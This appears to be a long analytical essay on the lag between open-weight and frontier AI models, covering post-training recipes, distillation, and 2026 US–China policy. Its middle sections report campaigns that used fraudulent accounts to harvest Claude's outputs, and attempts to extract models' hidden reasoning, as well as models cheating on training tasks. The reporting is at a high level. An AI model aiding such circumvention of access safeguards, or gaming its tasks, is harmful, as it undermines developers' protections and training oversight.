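In the same month, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a result in *LIMA* that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples. Most were good answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote another 200 themselves. In a test with 300 prompts, crowd workers rated the model's reply as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. Their model usually beat the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

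Zhou and colleagues explained this with the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it only which style to use with users. Other experiments in the paper fit this hypothesis. The 1,000 examples contained no conversations with several turns, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After fine-tuning that also included 30 such dialogues, it failed in 1 of 46. Training a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers did not improve its responses, but training it on better answers did.

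The two papers agree that the base model supplies the knowledge. They differ mainly on how good the finished assistants are, and the imitation study is more convincing on this point. LIMA's comparisons with other models relied on the preferences of people or GPT-4, the same measure that had hidden the imitation models' weaknesses. The 43 per cent also includes ties, so raters preferred GPT-4's reply outright in the other 57 per cent. LIMA is good evidence that a model needs few examples to learn to hold a conversation, but much weaker evidence that such a model comes close to GPT-4 in other ways.

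### What a documented recipe now takes

Stronger base models removed much of the original obstacle. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete post-training recipe for Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The 405-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 80.0 on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction following, compared with 80.5 for the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a reversal of the 2023 pattern, the model was about level with GPT-4o on most of the tests of knowledge and skill but scored 51.4 to GPT-4o's 65.0 on the chat test AlpacaEval.

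Lambert and colleagues used much more data than LIMA. They started with 23 million candidate prompts and removed those that overlapped with their tests. They used about 940,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, then about 354,000 preference pairs for a version of DPO that adjusts for the length of replies. GPT-4o wrote many of the mathematics problems and solutions, so even this open recipe depended partly on a closed model.

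The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, as it later was in Olmo 3. The table shows the scores of the largest model after each stage.

| After | Average of nine tests | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning | 76.3 | 63.4 | 30.4 |
| preference training | 79.0 | 59.9 | 49.8 |
| reinforcement learning | 80.0 | 67.3 | 51.4 |

Preference training mostly improved chat but lowered the mathematics score, which reinforcement learning then raised above its earlier level. In the 70-billion-parameter version, reinforcement learning left the overall average unchanged at 76.2, so it was still only a minor final step in this recipe.

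Post-training already affected more than style, however. Three groups started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, and their assistants scored 41.9 (Nous Research's Hermes 3), 56.4 (Meta's own version) and 63.0 (Tülu 3) on MATH. Lambert and colleagues warn that some low scores in their comparison come from badly formatted answers, so not all of the difference is due to mathematical skill.

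Post-training took on a much bigger role with reasoning models. Ettinger and colleagues list scores for two generations of 32-billion-parameter models: OLMo 2, which is not a reasoning model, and Olmo 3.1 Think, which is. From the first generation to the second, the base model's score on MATH rose from 31.0 to 43.8, while the finished model's rose from 49.2 to 96.2. The finished model's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 0.9 to 78.1.

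Gains like these are hard to reconcile with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the view that post-training teaches only style. The hypothesis still looks reasonable for factual knowledge, since the score on PopQA, a test of facts about less famous subjects, fell from 37.2 to 30.9. The boundary between base training and post-training has also blurred. Olmo 3's developers put instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of base training to prepare the model for post-training, so some of the improvement that appears after post-training began earlier.

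All this costs far more than Alpaca did. For the supervised stage, the Olmo team trained four copies of the 32-billion-parameter model at different learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. This cost about $74,000 at the team's price of $2 per GPU hour. The initial reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to technical faults. The team later continued it for 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think. Those 21 days cost about $226,000, over 2,000 times as much as training Alpaca.

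Even that is a small project by frontier standards. The entire original Olmo 3 Think run, from base training to the finished model, cost about $2.75 million, not counting the experiments on smaller models that produced the recipe. The finished model came close to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 of the same size, which was trained on about six times as many tokens, but scored 10 points lower on the science test GPQA. Another team can copy the published recipe but will still need some trial and error. Ettinger and colleagues explain that developers have to search for the best settings again for each new base model because theory offers little guidance on post-training, particularly on reinforcement learning.

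## Learning from the outputs of frontier models

In 2023, fine-tuning a small model on ChatGPT's replies copied ChatGPT's style but little of its ability. By 2026, the same basic method was the subject of a diplomatic dispute. American officials and developers of closed models accused Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and said this was a main reason those companies kept up.

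Open-weight developers are closer to the frontier than the lag formula predicts for a tenfold compute disadvantage. Epoch AI considered three ways they could make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying the frontier's methods, and training on the outputs of frontier models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps open-weight developers more than it helps frontier developers.

### Inventing and copying methods

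Epoch AI expects developers with more compute to innovate faster, if anything, because it takes a lot of compute to find out whether an idea works at scale. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Still, developers short of chips have good reason to look for savings. DeepSeek came up with MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it writes, and GRPO, a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. Richer developers may also be more cautious, because a risky giant training run costs them more if it fails.

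Kimi K3 is some evidence on the other side. Writing in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, traced the idea behind its attention mechanism largely to academic work from late 2024. The idea had reached frontier-scale models by mid-2026. But Moonshot AI published its own version, so closed developers can use it too.

Developers copy one another through gossip, job moves and reconstruction from public hints. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because rivals then put serious effort into it. After OpenAI announced o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculatively guesses ten times that for o1. But open models are the easiest to copy from, and rich developers copy too. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about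 two weeks after o1's announcement.

Epoch AI doubts that copying favours the poorer side by anything like a factor of ten. That seems right, though it may still favour them somewhat. In Lambert's *Open models recap*, a podcast with Florian Brand of Prime Intellect, Lambert recalls a Kimi engineer's remark that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier. A follower can skip approaches that the leader has already tried without success.

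### Why a stronger model's answers are useful

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token. Closed services don't reveal those probabilities, so most people now use the word for fine-tuning on replies written by a stronger model (the "teacher"), using the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss.

For reasoning and agent work, such text provides far more information than reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens while trying to repair a program. The tests produce only one result, pass or fail, and it takes many such results to identify which steps helped. A teacher model's successful attempt of the same length provides 10,000 separate training targets, including the intermediate reasoning and tool calls. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that a developer can also choose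 which skills to acquire by choosing the prompts.

Learning from frontier models' outputs favours poorer developers, because frontier developers have no stronger outside model to learn from. They distil their own large models into smaller ones, but only after paying to train the large ones. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Anyone who trains on these companies' model outputs gets part of the benefit of that work without most of the cost.

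### R1 and its students

DeepSeek ran the clearest public test, training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1. At around 5,000 tokens each, the examples came to about 4 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
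| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Epoch AI expressed the gain as the extra pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same score. Such a model would need several times as much compute on GPQA and several orders of magnitude more on MATH.

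The difference probably has two causes. MATH problems draw on a limited stock of school techniques that the base models had already met, so a model that learns to write out and check its steps can solve most of them. On GPQA, careful reasoning can't replace a missing fact, and a smaller model has room for fewer facts. Even the 32-billion-parameter student is far smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters, although it uses only 37 billion at a time. The smallest student kept 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it kept only 19 per cent of R1's margin over the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

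MATH is also too easy to show what the students lack, so its scores alone would suggest that distillation had nearly removed the need for large models. AIME requires hardly any more factual knowledge than MATH, but the smallest student scored 28.9 on it, compared with R1's 79.8.

### How much of a tenfold gap?

There is little evidence from broader sets of tests. Olmo 3 came close to Qwen 3 with about a sixth of the training tokens, using a recipe that included distillation among other improvements. Epoch AI therefore treats the sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. Its other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because user preference also made the imitation models of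 2023 look better than they were, and the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. If distillation reduced the effective disadvantage from tenfold to threefold, for example, the lag formula would give 4.4 months instead of nine. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may be good mainly at the skills their developers chose to test, and would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. The lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks is consistent with that warning, though it doesn't show that distillation was responsible.

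### Reinforcement learning still has to happen at home

A model trained on a stronger model's solutions still needs reinforcement learning, in which it makes its own attempts and learns from their results. This teaches it to avoid the mistakes that it actually makes. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and a rival's model can't generate them in its place. The open-weight developers run this stage themselves. According to the published recipes that Lambert lists, Kimi K2.5 had one round of supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning across several kinds of task, while GLM-5 had three successive stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agent work and general use.

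Distillation makes the start of reinforcement learning more productive. A model that fails every attempt at a task gets the same reward each time, so it has nothing to learn from. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model succeeds once in a thousand tries and makes 64 attempts. Its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6 per cent. If training on a teacher's examples first raises its success rate to 5 per cent, that chance becomes 96 per cent.

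A teacher isn't strictly necessary even for learning to reason. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that DeepSeek had already shown this with an experimental version of R1, which learned to reason from a base model through reinforcement learning alone. The process was less efficient and the result slightly odd, but it worked. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, thinks the harder problems are building varied practice tasks and stopping models from cheating on them, which a developer has to solve with or without a teacher.

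Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, disagrees, arguing that distillation matters more in the age of reinforcement learning because a frontier model can grade the student's attempts. Lambert objects that a large final run involves tens of millions of attempts. Paying a model like Claude Fable 5 to grade them all would be very expensive and slow, and its grades might be no more useful than those of a smaller model built for the job. Lambert is more convincing on cost, at least for the strongest teachers, but that doesn't rule out smaller experiments, and Anthropic has reported one.

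### The accusations and the replies

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these details:

| Developer | Alleged exchanges | What they targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |
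| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agent work, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. It said technical records tied each campaign to a particular company "with high confidence". When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

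Anthropic's September report gave higher numbers, attributing 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba and over 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Two days before the report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA had named six Chinese companies in an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. Exchange counts show attempts to learn from Claude but provide little evidence of what the models learned.

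Several leading Chinese developers dispute that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The most detailed reply came from China's Ministry of Commerce in July. It flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but called distillation widespread in both countries, as CSET's introduction to its translation of the statement points out. The ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, accused Washington of "double standards" and threatened countermeasures, according to The News' *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*.

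Chinese officials had taken a softer line in private. At talks in Chengdu that month, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against outright theft, an American official told Reuters (in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). They made no concrete commitments.

The ministry is right that American developers distil too. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports that Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. But learning from a model whose developer has published the weights is different from using false accounts to collect the outputs of a closed one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, separates authorised from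 adversarial distillation on similar grounds. Lambert would rather call the adversarial kind "jailbreaking or abuse", because academics and small companies depend on the authorised kind.

### The White House after Kimi K3

The American government had raised the issue before Kimi K3 existed. In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote a memo about foreign distillation campaigns, and the State Department told its embassies to draw attention to alleged theft by Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot (Quartz, 2026).

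Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a week Kratsios accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, and on 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and export blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns. At the same time, the administration defended open-weight models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) presents this as a basis for acting against particular Chinese companies without restricting open models broadly, although officials also hinted at limits on American use of Chinese models.

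The claim about Fable is doubtful. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only about five weeks before K3 appeared, and in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert concludes from this timing that Fable probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. Five weeks is too short for a new pretraining run, but a developer might be able to add some examples late in post-training, and MiniMax's switch within a day shows how quickly one can start collecting outputs. Earlier Claude models are much more plausible teachers, since Anthropic had reported Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges five months before.

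### How much did it matter?

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert concluded from the February figures that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. The exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax would contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, compared with about 20 billion in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data. Lambert thought that much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, but doubted that distillation was a crucial factor or that its effect on the lag would be easy to measure. After K3 came out, Lambert judged that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree".

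Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gives distillation more weight. Khan estimates that the Chinese lag of three to six months could almost double without it, Hindustan Times reports. This is similar to the Institute for Progress estimate, mentioned earlier, that distillation cuts the American lead by about half.

Lambert's and Khan's views are closer than they sound. Lambert thinks a developer can gain "a few months on a specific domain", particularly a new one where American models are far ahead, such as the research-level physics problems in the benchmark CritPt. Khan's doubling also amounts to a few months, but in all domains. They differ over how far the benefit extends beyond the skills the developer asked the teacher model about, and nobody outside the Chinese companies has the data to settle that.

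80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models six and a half months behind, despite the sixteenfold gap in compute mentioned earlier. Distillation is not the only possible reason this lag is shorter than expected. Lambert and Brand also point to chips that Chinese developers rent abroad or smuggle in, and to their having fewer users, which leaves more compute for training.

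If the developers lost access to frontier models, they could pay experts to write solutions, as American companies already do on a large scale. Beren expects Chinese companies to manage this and thinks they use models mainly because people are slower and more expensive. The developers could also train on the outputs of weaker models. Researchers who build open data sets for reasoning have repeatedly found that the strongest model isn't the best teacher, and one of the best sets still relies on QwQ-32B, an old open-weight model from Alibaba. Lambert says nobody knows why. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* therefore predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies that lack data from businesses of their own.

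ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil rivals' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. He reasoned that distillation can help a company keep closing the gap with its rivals but makes it hard to get ahead of them.

### Closing off access

Anthropic responded in February with better detection, stricter account checks and information-sharing with other companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now exchange information about covert distillation, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that newer measures had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in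 OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Hidden reasoning is worth protecting because student models learn more from it than from a summary, as OpenAI confirmed in an experiment on coding and defensive security tasks. Protecting it may lose Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, and O'Shei complains that customers lose an early warning when an agent starts to go wrong. Even a 99 per cent cut might leave enough to be useful. If it applied evenly to the more than 180 million messages that Anthropic attributed to five Chinese companies over five months, more than 1.8 million would remain, over twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used to train R1's student models.

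A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.4 instead. New American limits on renting chips abroad, in force since 19 November, could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing altogether. By the earlier formula for a lag that grows between releases, going from six months to a year would add three months to the average lag if no other open-weight developer filled the gap.

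The October measures have not yet clearly changed the measured lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, but the company had probably collected most of its training data before the measures. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. It also reports an 18-point gap on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, up from 12 in late October, but nearly all of the increase came from Anthropic's release of the stronger Claude Fable 5.2. Many Chinese developers have turned to Google's models as teachers, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. As long as one strong closed model remains a usable teacher, the restrictions on the others will affect the lag less than the drop in collected data suggests.

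## Who pays for models that are given away

A developer that can match the frontier still has to decide whether to publish its model's weights. Any forecast of the lag therefore depends partly on whether companies will keep giving away models that cost them millions or billions of dollars. Several companies changed their policy on this during 2026, some more than once.

### Commoditize your complement

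In 2024, soon after Meta released Llama 3, a contributor to the forum LessWrong described a failing prediction that open models would fall far behind. Training a strong model cost around $10 million and might soon cost $1 billion, so giving one away seemed to make no business sense. Yet Meta and others kept releasing open models.

The main answer in the discussion was that Meta was "commoditizing its complement". Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other, so a printer company gains if ink becomes so cheap that nobody can make much money from it. Meta earns its money from advertising on its social networks. A rival that controlled the best language models might use its profits to build something that drew users away from those networks. Free Llama models were a kind of insurance against this. Meta was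 worth about $1.2 trillion at the time, so a $1 billion model would have cost it less than 0.1 per cent of its value.

The argument also implies that a company releasing free models to spoil a rival's market should stay close to the frontier without trying to lead. It needs a model good enough that customers stop paying the rival, and it gains little by going much further. Because training takes a long time, it has to aim at the rival's next model instead of the current one. It should lose interest if language models stop improving and no longer look like a threat.

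Others in the discussion disagreed about whether free models could stay close. One participant expected them to because returns on extra spending diminish, so a $100 million model might not be far behind a $1 billion one. A critic replied that returns diminish in how well models predict text, but may not in what the models can do. Benchmark scores can't settle the question, because they flatten near 100 per cent. Another critic objected that closed developers would keep their best methods secret and benefit just as much from any published ones. The participant conceded the second point and claimed only that open models would become powerful, not that the gap would shrink. Secrecy has mattered less than the critics feared, since open models are still only months behind.

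### What American companies did next

Meta's record fits the argument only in part. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 when GPT-4 was 16 months old, about the lag one would expect from a company aiming for "good enough", but Zuckerberg publicly aimed for the lead. AI Central reports that Meta released its first closed model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), Meta called Muse Spark "not suitable for open sourcing" and later promised to open it. In August Meta announced a smaller version, Muse Glimmer, with weights "coming soon". Neither model's weights were out by 3 September.

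By that argument, Meta would stop giving models away when the threat from rival models faded. Instead, the threat grew, and Meta kept spending on models but stopped giving away the best ones. This may be because Chinese companies were by then supplying good free models, so Meta no longer had to pay for them itself.

Nvidia is a better example, because it sells the chips that run AI models and gives its Nemotron models away. The newsletter A Letter a Day puts Nvidia's investment in open-weight models at $26 billion, and argues that every dollar a closed developer keeps as profit is a dollar that nobody spends on chips. Amazon has a similar interest because it rents out computing power. RedMonk reports that in 2025 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts he wouldn't give away something that had cost billions to build. A year later Amazon released Ergo, the strongest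 American open-weight model. Ergo is almost six months behind the frontier, which again suggests that the aim is a model that is "good enough".

The argument explains OpenAI's gpt-oss models less well, because OpenAI sells access to models and so gave away its own product. But OpenAI probably lost few sales, because the gpt-oss models were only about as good as its older o4-mini and it released GPT-5 in the same month.

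Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has no large established business to protect. In July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weight model built for customers who want to adapt it heavily, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Interconnects judged Inkling strong but not in the same class as Kimi K3.

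The prediction about quality has held up well, since none of these American companies has published a model that leads the field, but the idea that a rich company will keep publishing for as long as it feels threatened has held up less well.

### Why Chinese developers publish

Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai also give away their main product. Interconnects argues that most Chinese developers want to build the best models they can, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and that they first published weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. An American company that would never send its data to a Chinese service can run a downloaded model on its own machines.

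American chip controls probably strengthened these reasons. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes two shocks in late 2022. The United States restricted exports of the most powerful chips in October, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT the next month. A company with too few chips can't serve everyone who wants its model. After Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time. If Moonshot publishes the weights, hosting companies with more chips can serve those users. Moonshot earns nothing directly from these users, but it might not have been able to serve them anyway.

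Publishing models is a poor way to earn money, however. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla's finding that open models account for 20 per cent of tokens used but only 4 per cent of revenue. Open models therefore bring in about a sixth as much per token as closed ones, and some of that goes to hosting companies.

Other sources of money make up the difference:

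- **Other businesses.** Alibaba uses its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud service.
- **Investors.** Moonshot raised money in October at a valuation of about $50 billion and hopes to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).
- **The Chinese state.** RedMonk points to a national AI investment fund of $8 billion. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, adds state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

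The House report treats free models as a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. It notes that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". According to Interconnects, however, companies began publishing models for their own reasons, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly backed open source only in July 2026. The second account seems to explain better how the practice began, and $8 billion is less than Anthropic spends on computing in a single quarter. But state backing may matter more from now on. Companies with commercial motives will each stop when they can earn more by closing their models, whereas a state policy could lead all Chinese developers to continue at a loss or to stop together.

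### Stricter licences and later weights

Moonshot has tried to recover some of the money. Kimi K2's licence, from July 2025, required only that very large commercial products display the model's name. Willison (2026) reports that the K3 licence requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months, counting its affiliates, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Seven providers were offering K3 through the OpenRouter marketplace the day its weights were released. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes similar terms for K3.1 Pro. These terms don't affect the measured lag, because anyone can still download the model, but they may reduce competition among hosts and keep prices higher.

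Alibaba has changed direction twice. It kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May 2026, then promised in July to publish the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Willison relays Ben Thompson's theory that Xi's speech influenced the decision. Alibaba put commercial restrictions on the large model but released a 27-billion-parameter version under the permissive Apache licence. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by mid-November Alibaba had unveiled its next flagship without releasing its weights.

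RedMonk also finds that companies are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, and thinks the delays are now more often for commercial reasons than for safety. The table combines RedMonk's figures with dates from Willison and Metro Libre.

| Model | Announced or first offered | Weights published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | April 2024 | July 2024 | 96 days |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2025 | never | – |
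| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | not by 3 September 2026 | at least 148 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 3 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 12 days |

All the long delays are Meta's. RedMonk puts the usual wait at 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often a hundred days or more for American ones. Even a short delay is a noticeable part of a short lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days, 12 of which passed after Moonshot had started selling access.

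### The threat of an American ban

On 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the American government again wanted to keep Chinese models out of the country. Officials had considered four measures in 2025:

1. putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence
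2. publishing a security advisory to discourage companies from using their models
3. allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
4. writing rules against the models under the government's powers to protect supply chains.

Colleagues who feared regulation would stifle innovation had blocked all four, but some of those colleagues had since left. In June, a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

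The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It argues that downloadable models let small companies and universities build on advanced AI without paying frontier-model prices, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and give defenders the same tools as attackers. It concedes that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories asked the government to fund computing and shared data sets, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

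None of the first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter, which included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, sold access to a closed frontier model, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out. This fits the complement argument, since companies that sell chips, cloud services or software benefit from cheap models. But Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, soon signed too, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, not including Anthropic.

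By mid-October the government had neither blacklisted the developers nor banned their models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A later Homeland Security order excluded DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The House report of 20 November recommended extending the ban to other Chinese models, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, but the government had not yet done so.

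A general ban wouldn't change the lag that researchers measure, because the files would stay on the internet, but it would lengthen the lag for American companies that obeyed. On 3 December, they would have had to use Ergo, which was six months behind the frontier, instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was three months behind.

### Chips and Chinese export licences

The rule of 16 November on renting chips abroad may affect future releases more than any ban on using the models. American suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing. The limit is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. On 330 of the older H800 chips, DeepSeek-V3's final training run would have taken almost a year. Chips have since become faster,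 but models also need more training now.

Restrictions on selling chips directly to China could also tighten. President Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only "older chips" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). A proposed Senate amendment to the annual defence bill would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips, but the House version had no comparable provision (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). Chinese developers have some alternatives. Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, according to AI Central.

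Beijing may also restrict releases. On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed export licences for the weights and other core technology of large models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would need a licence if it used at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on a recognised measure. No Chinese model is thought to have reached the compute threshold, but Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max exceed the parameter threshold. Models already public would be exempt, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rules become final. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, during the consultation.

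Under China's proposed export controls, selling access to a model through an API would need no licence, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). The controls could therefore push developers towards closed services. But the ministries plan automatic licences for open-source releases, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. If the final rules include these licences, the effect may be small. On 20 November, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the scope of the controls as unsettled.

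### If two or three developers stopped

If some developers stop releasing open models, the effect on the lag depends on how many equally good ones remain. In late 2025 The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, counted at least five Chinese developers whose open models equalled or beat the best American one. Suppose five equally good developers each release a model every 180 days, with the releases evenly spaced, and each release is the best open-weight model so far. A new best model then appears every 36 days. By the earlier formula, waiting for the next release adds half that interval, 18 days, to the average lag. The wait would add 30 days if two developers stopped and 45 if three did, so the average lag would rise by only 12 or 27 days.

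In August 2026, the open-weight developers below the top were nearly level. Willison reports that GLM-5.2 and the newest DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, and Alibaba's small Qwen 3.8 scored 52. Because the scores were so close, losing any one of these models would have made little difference.

Losing the leader, Moonshot, would matter more. If Moonshot had stopped publishing after Kimi K3, the lag on 3 December would have been at most about 175 days, the lag of Amazon's Ergo, compared with the actual 93. If Amazon had kept Ergo closed too, K3 would still have been available. It was 95 days behind when it was released in July and 224 days behind by 3 December. The lag on that date could not have exceeded 224 days even if every other developer had also stopped publishing after K3's release, because nobody can withdraw a published model. It might have been shorter,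 since another company's model could rank above K3.

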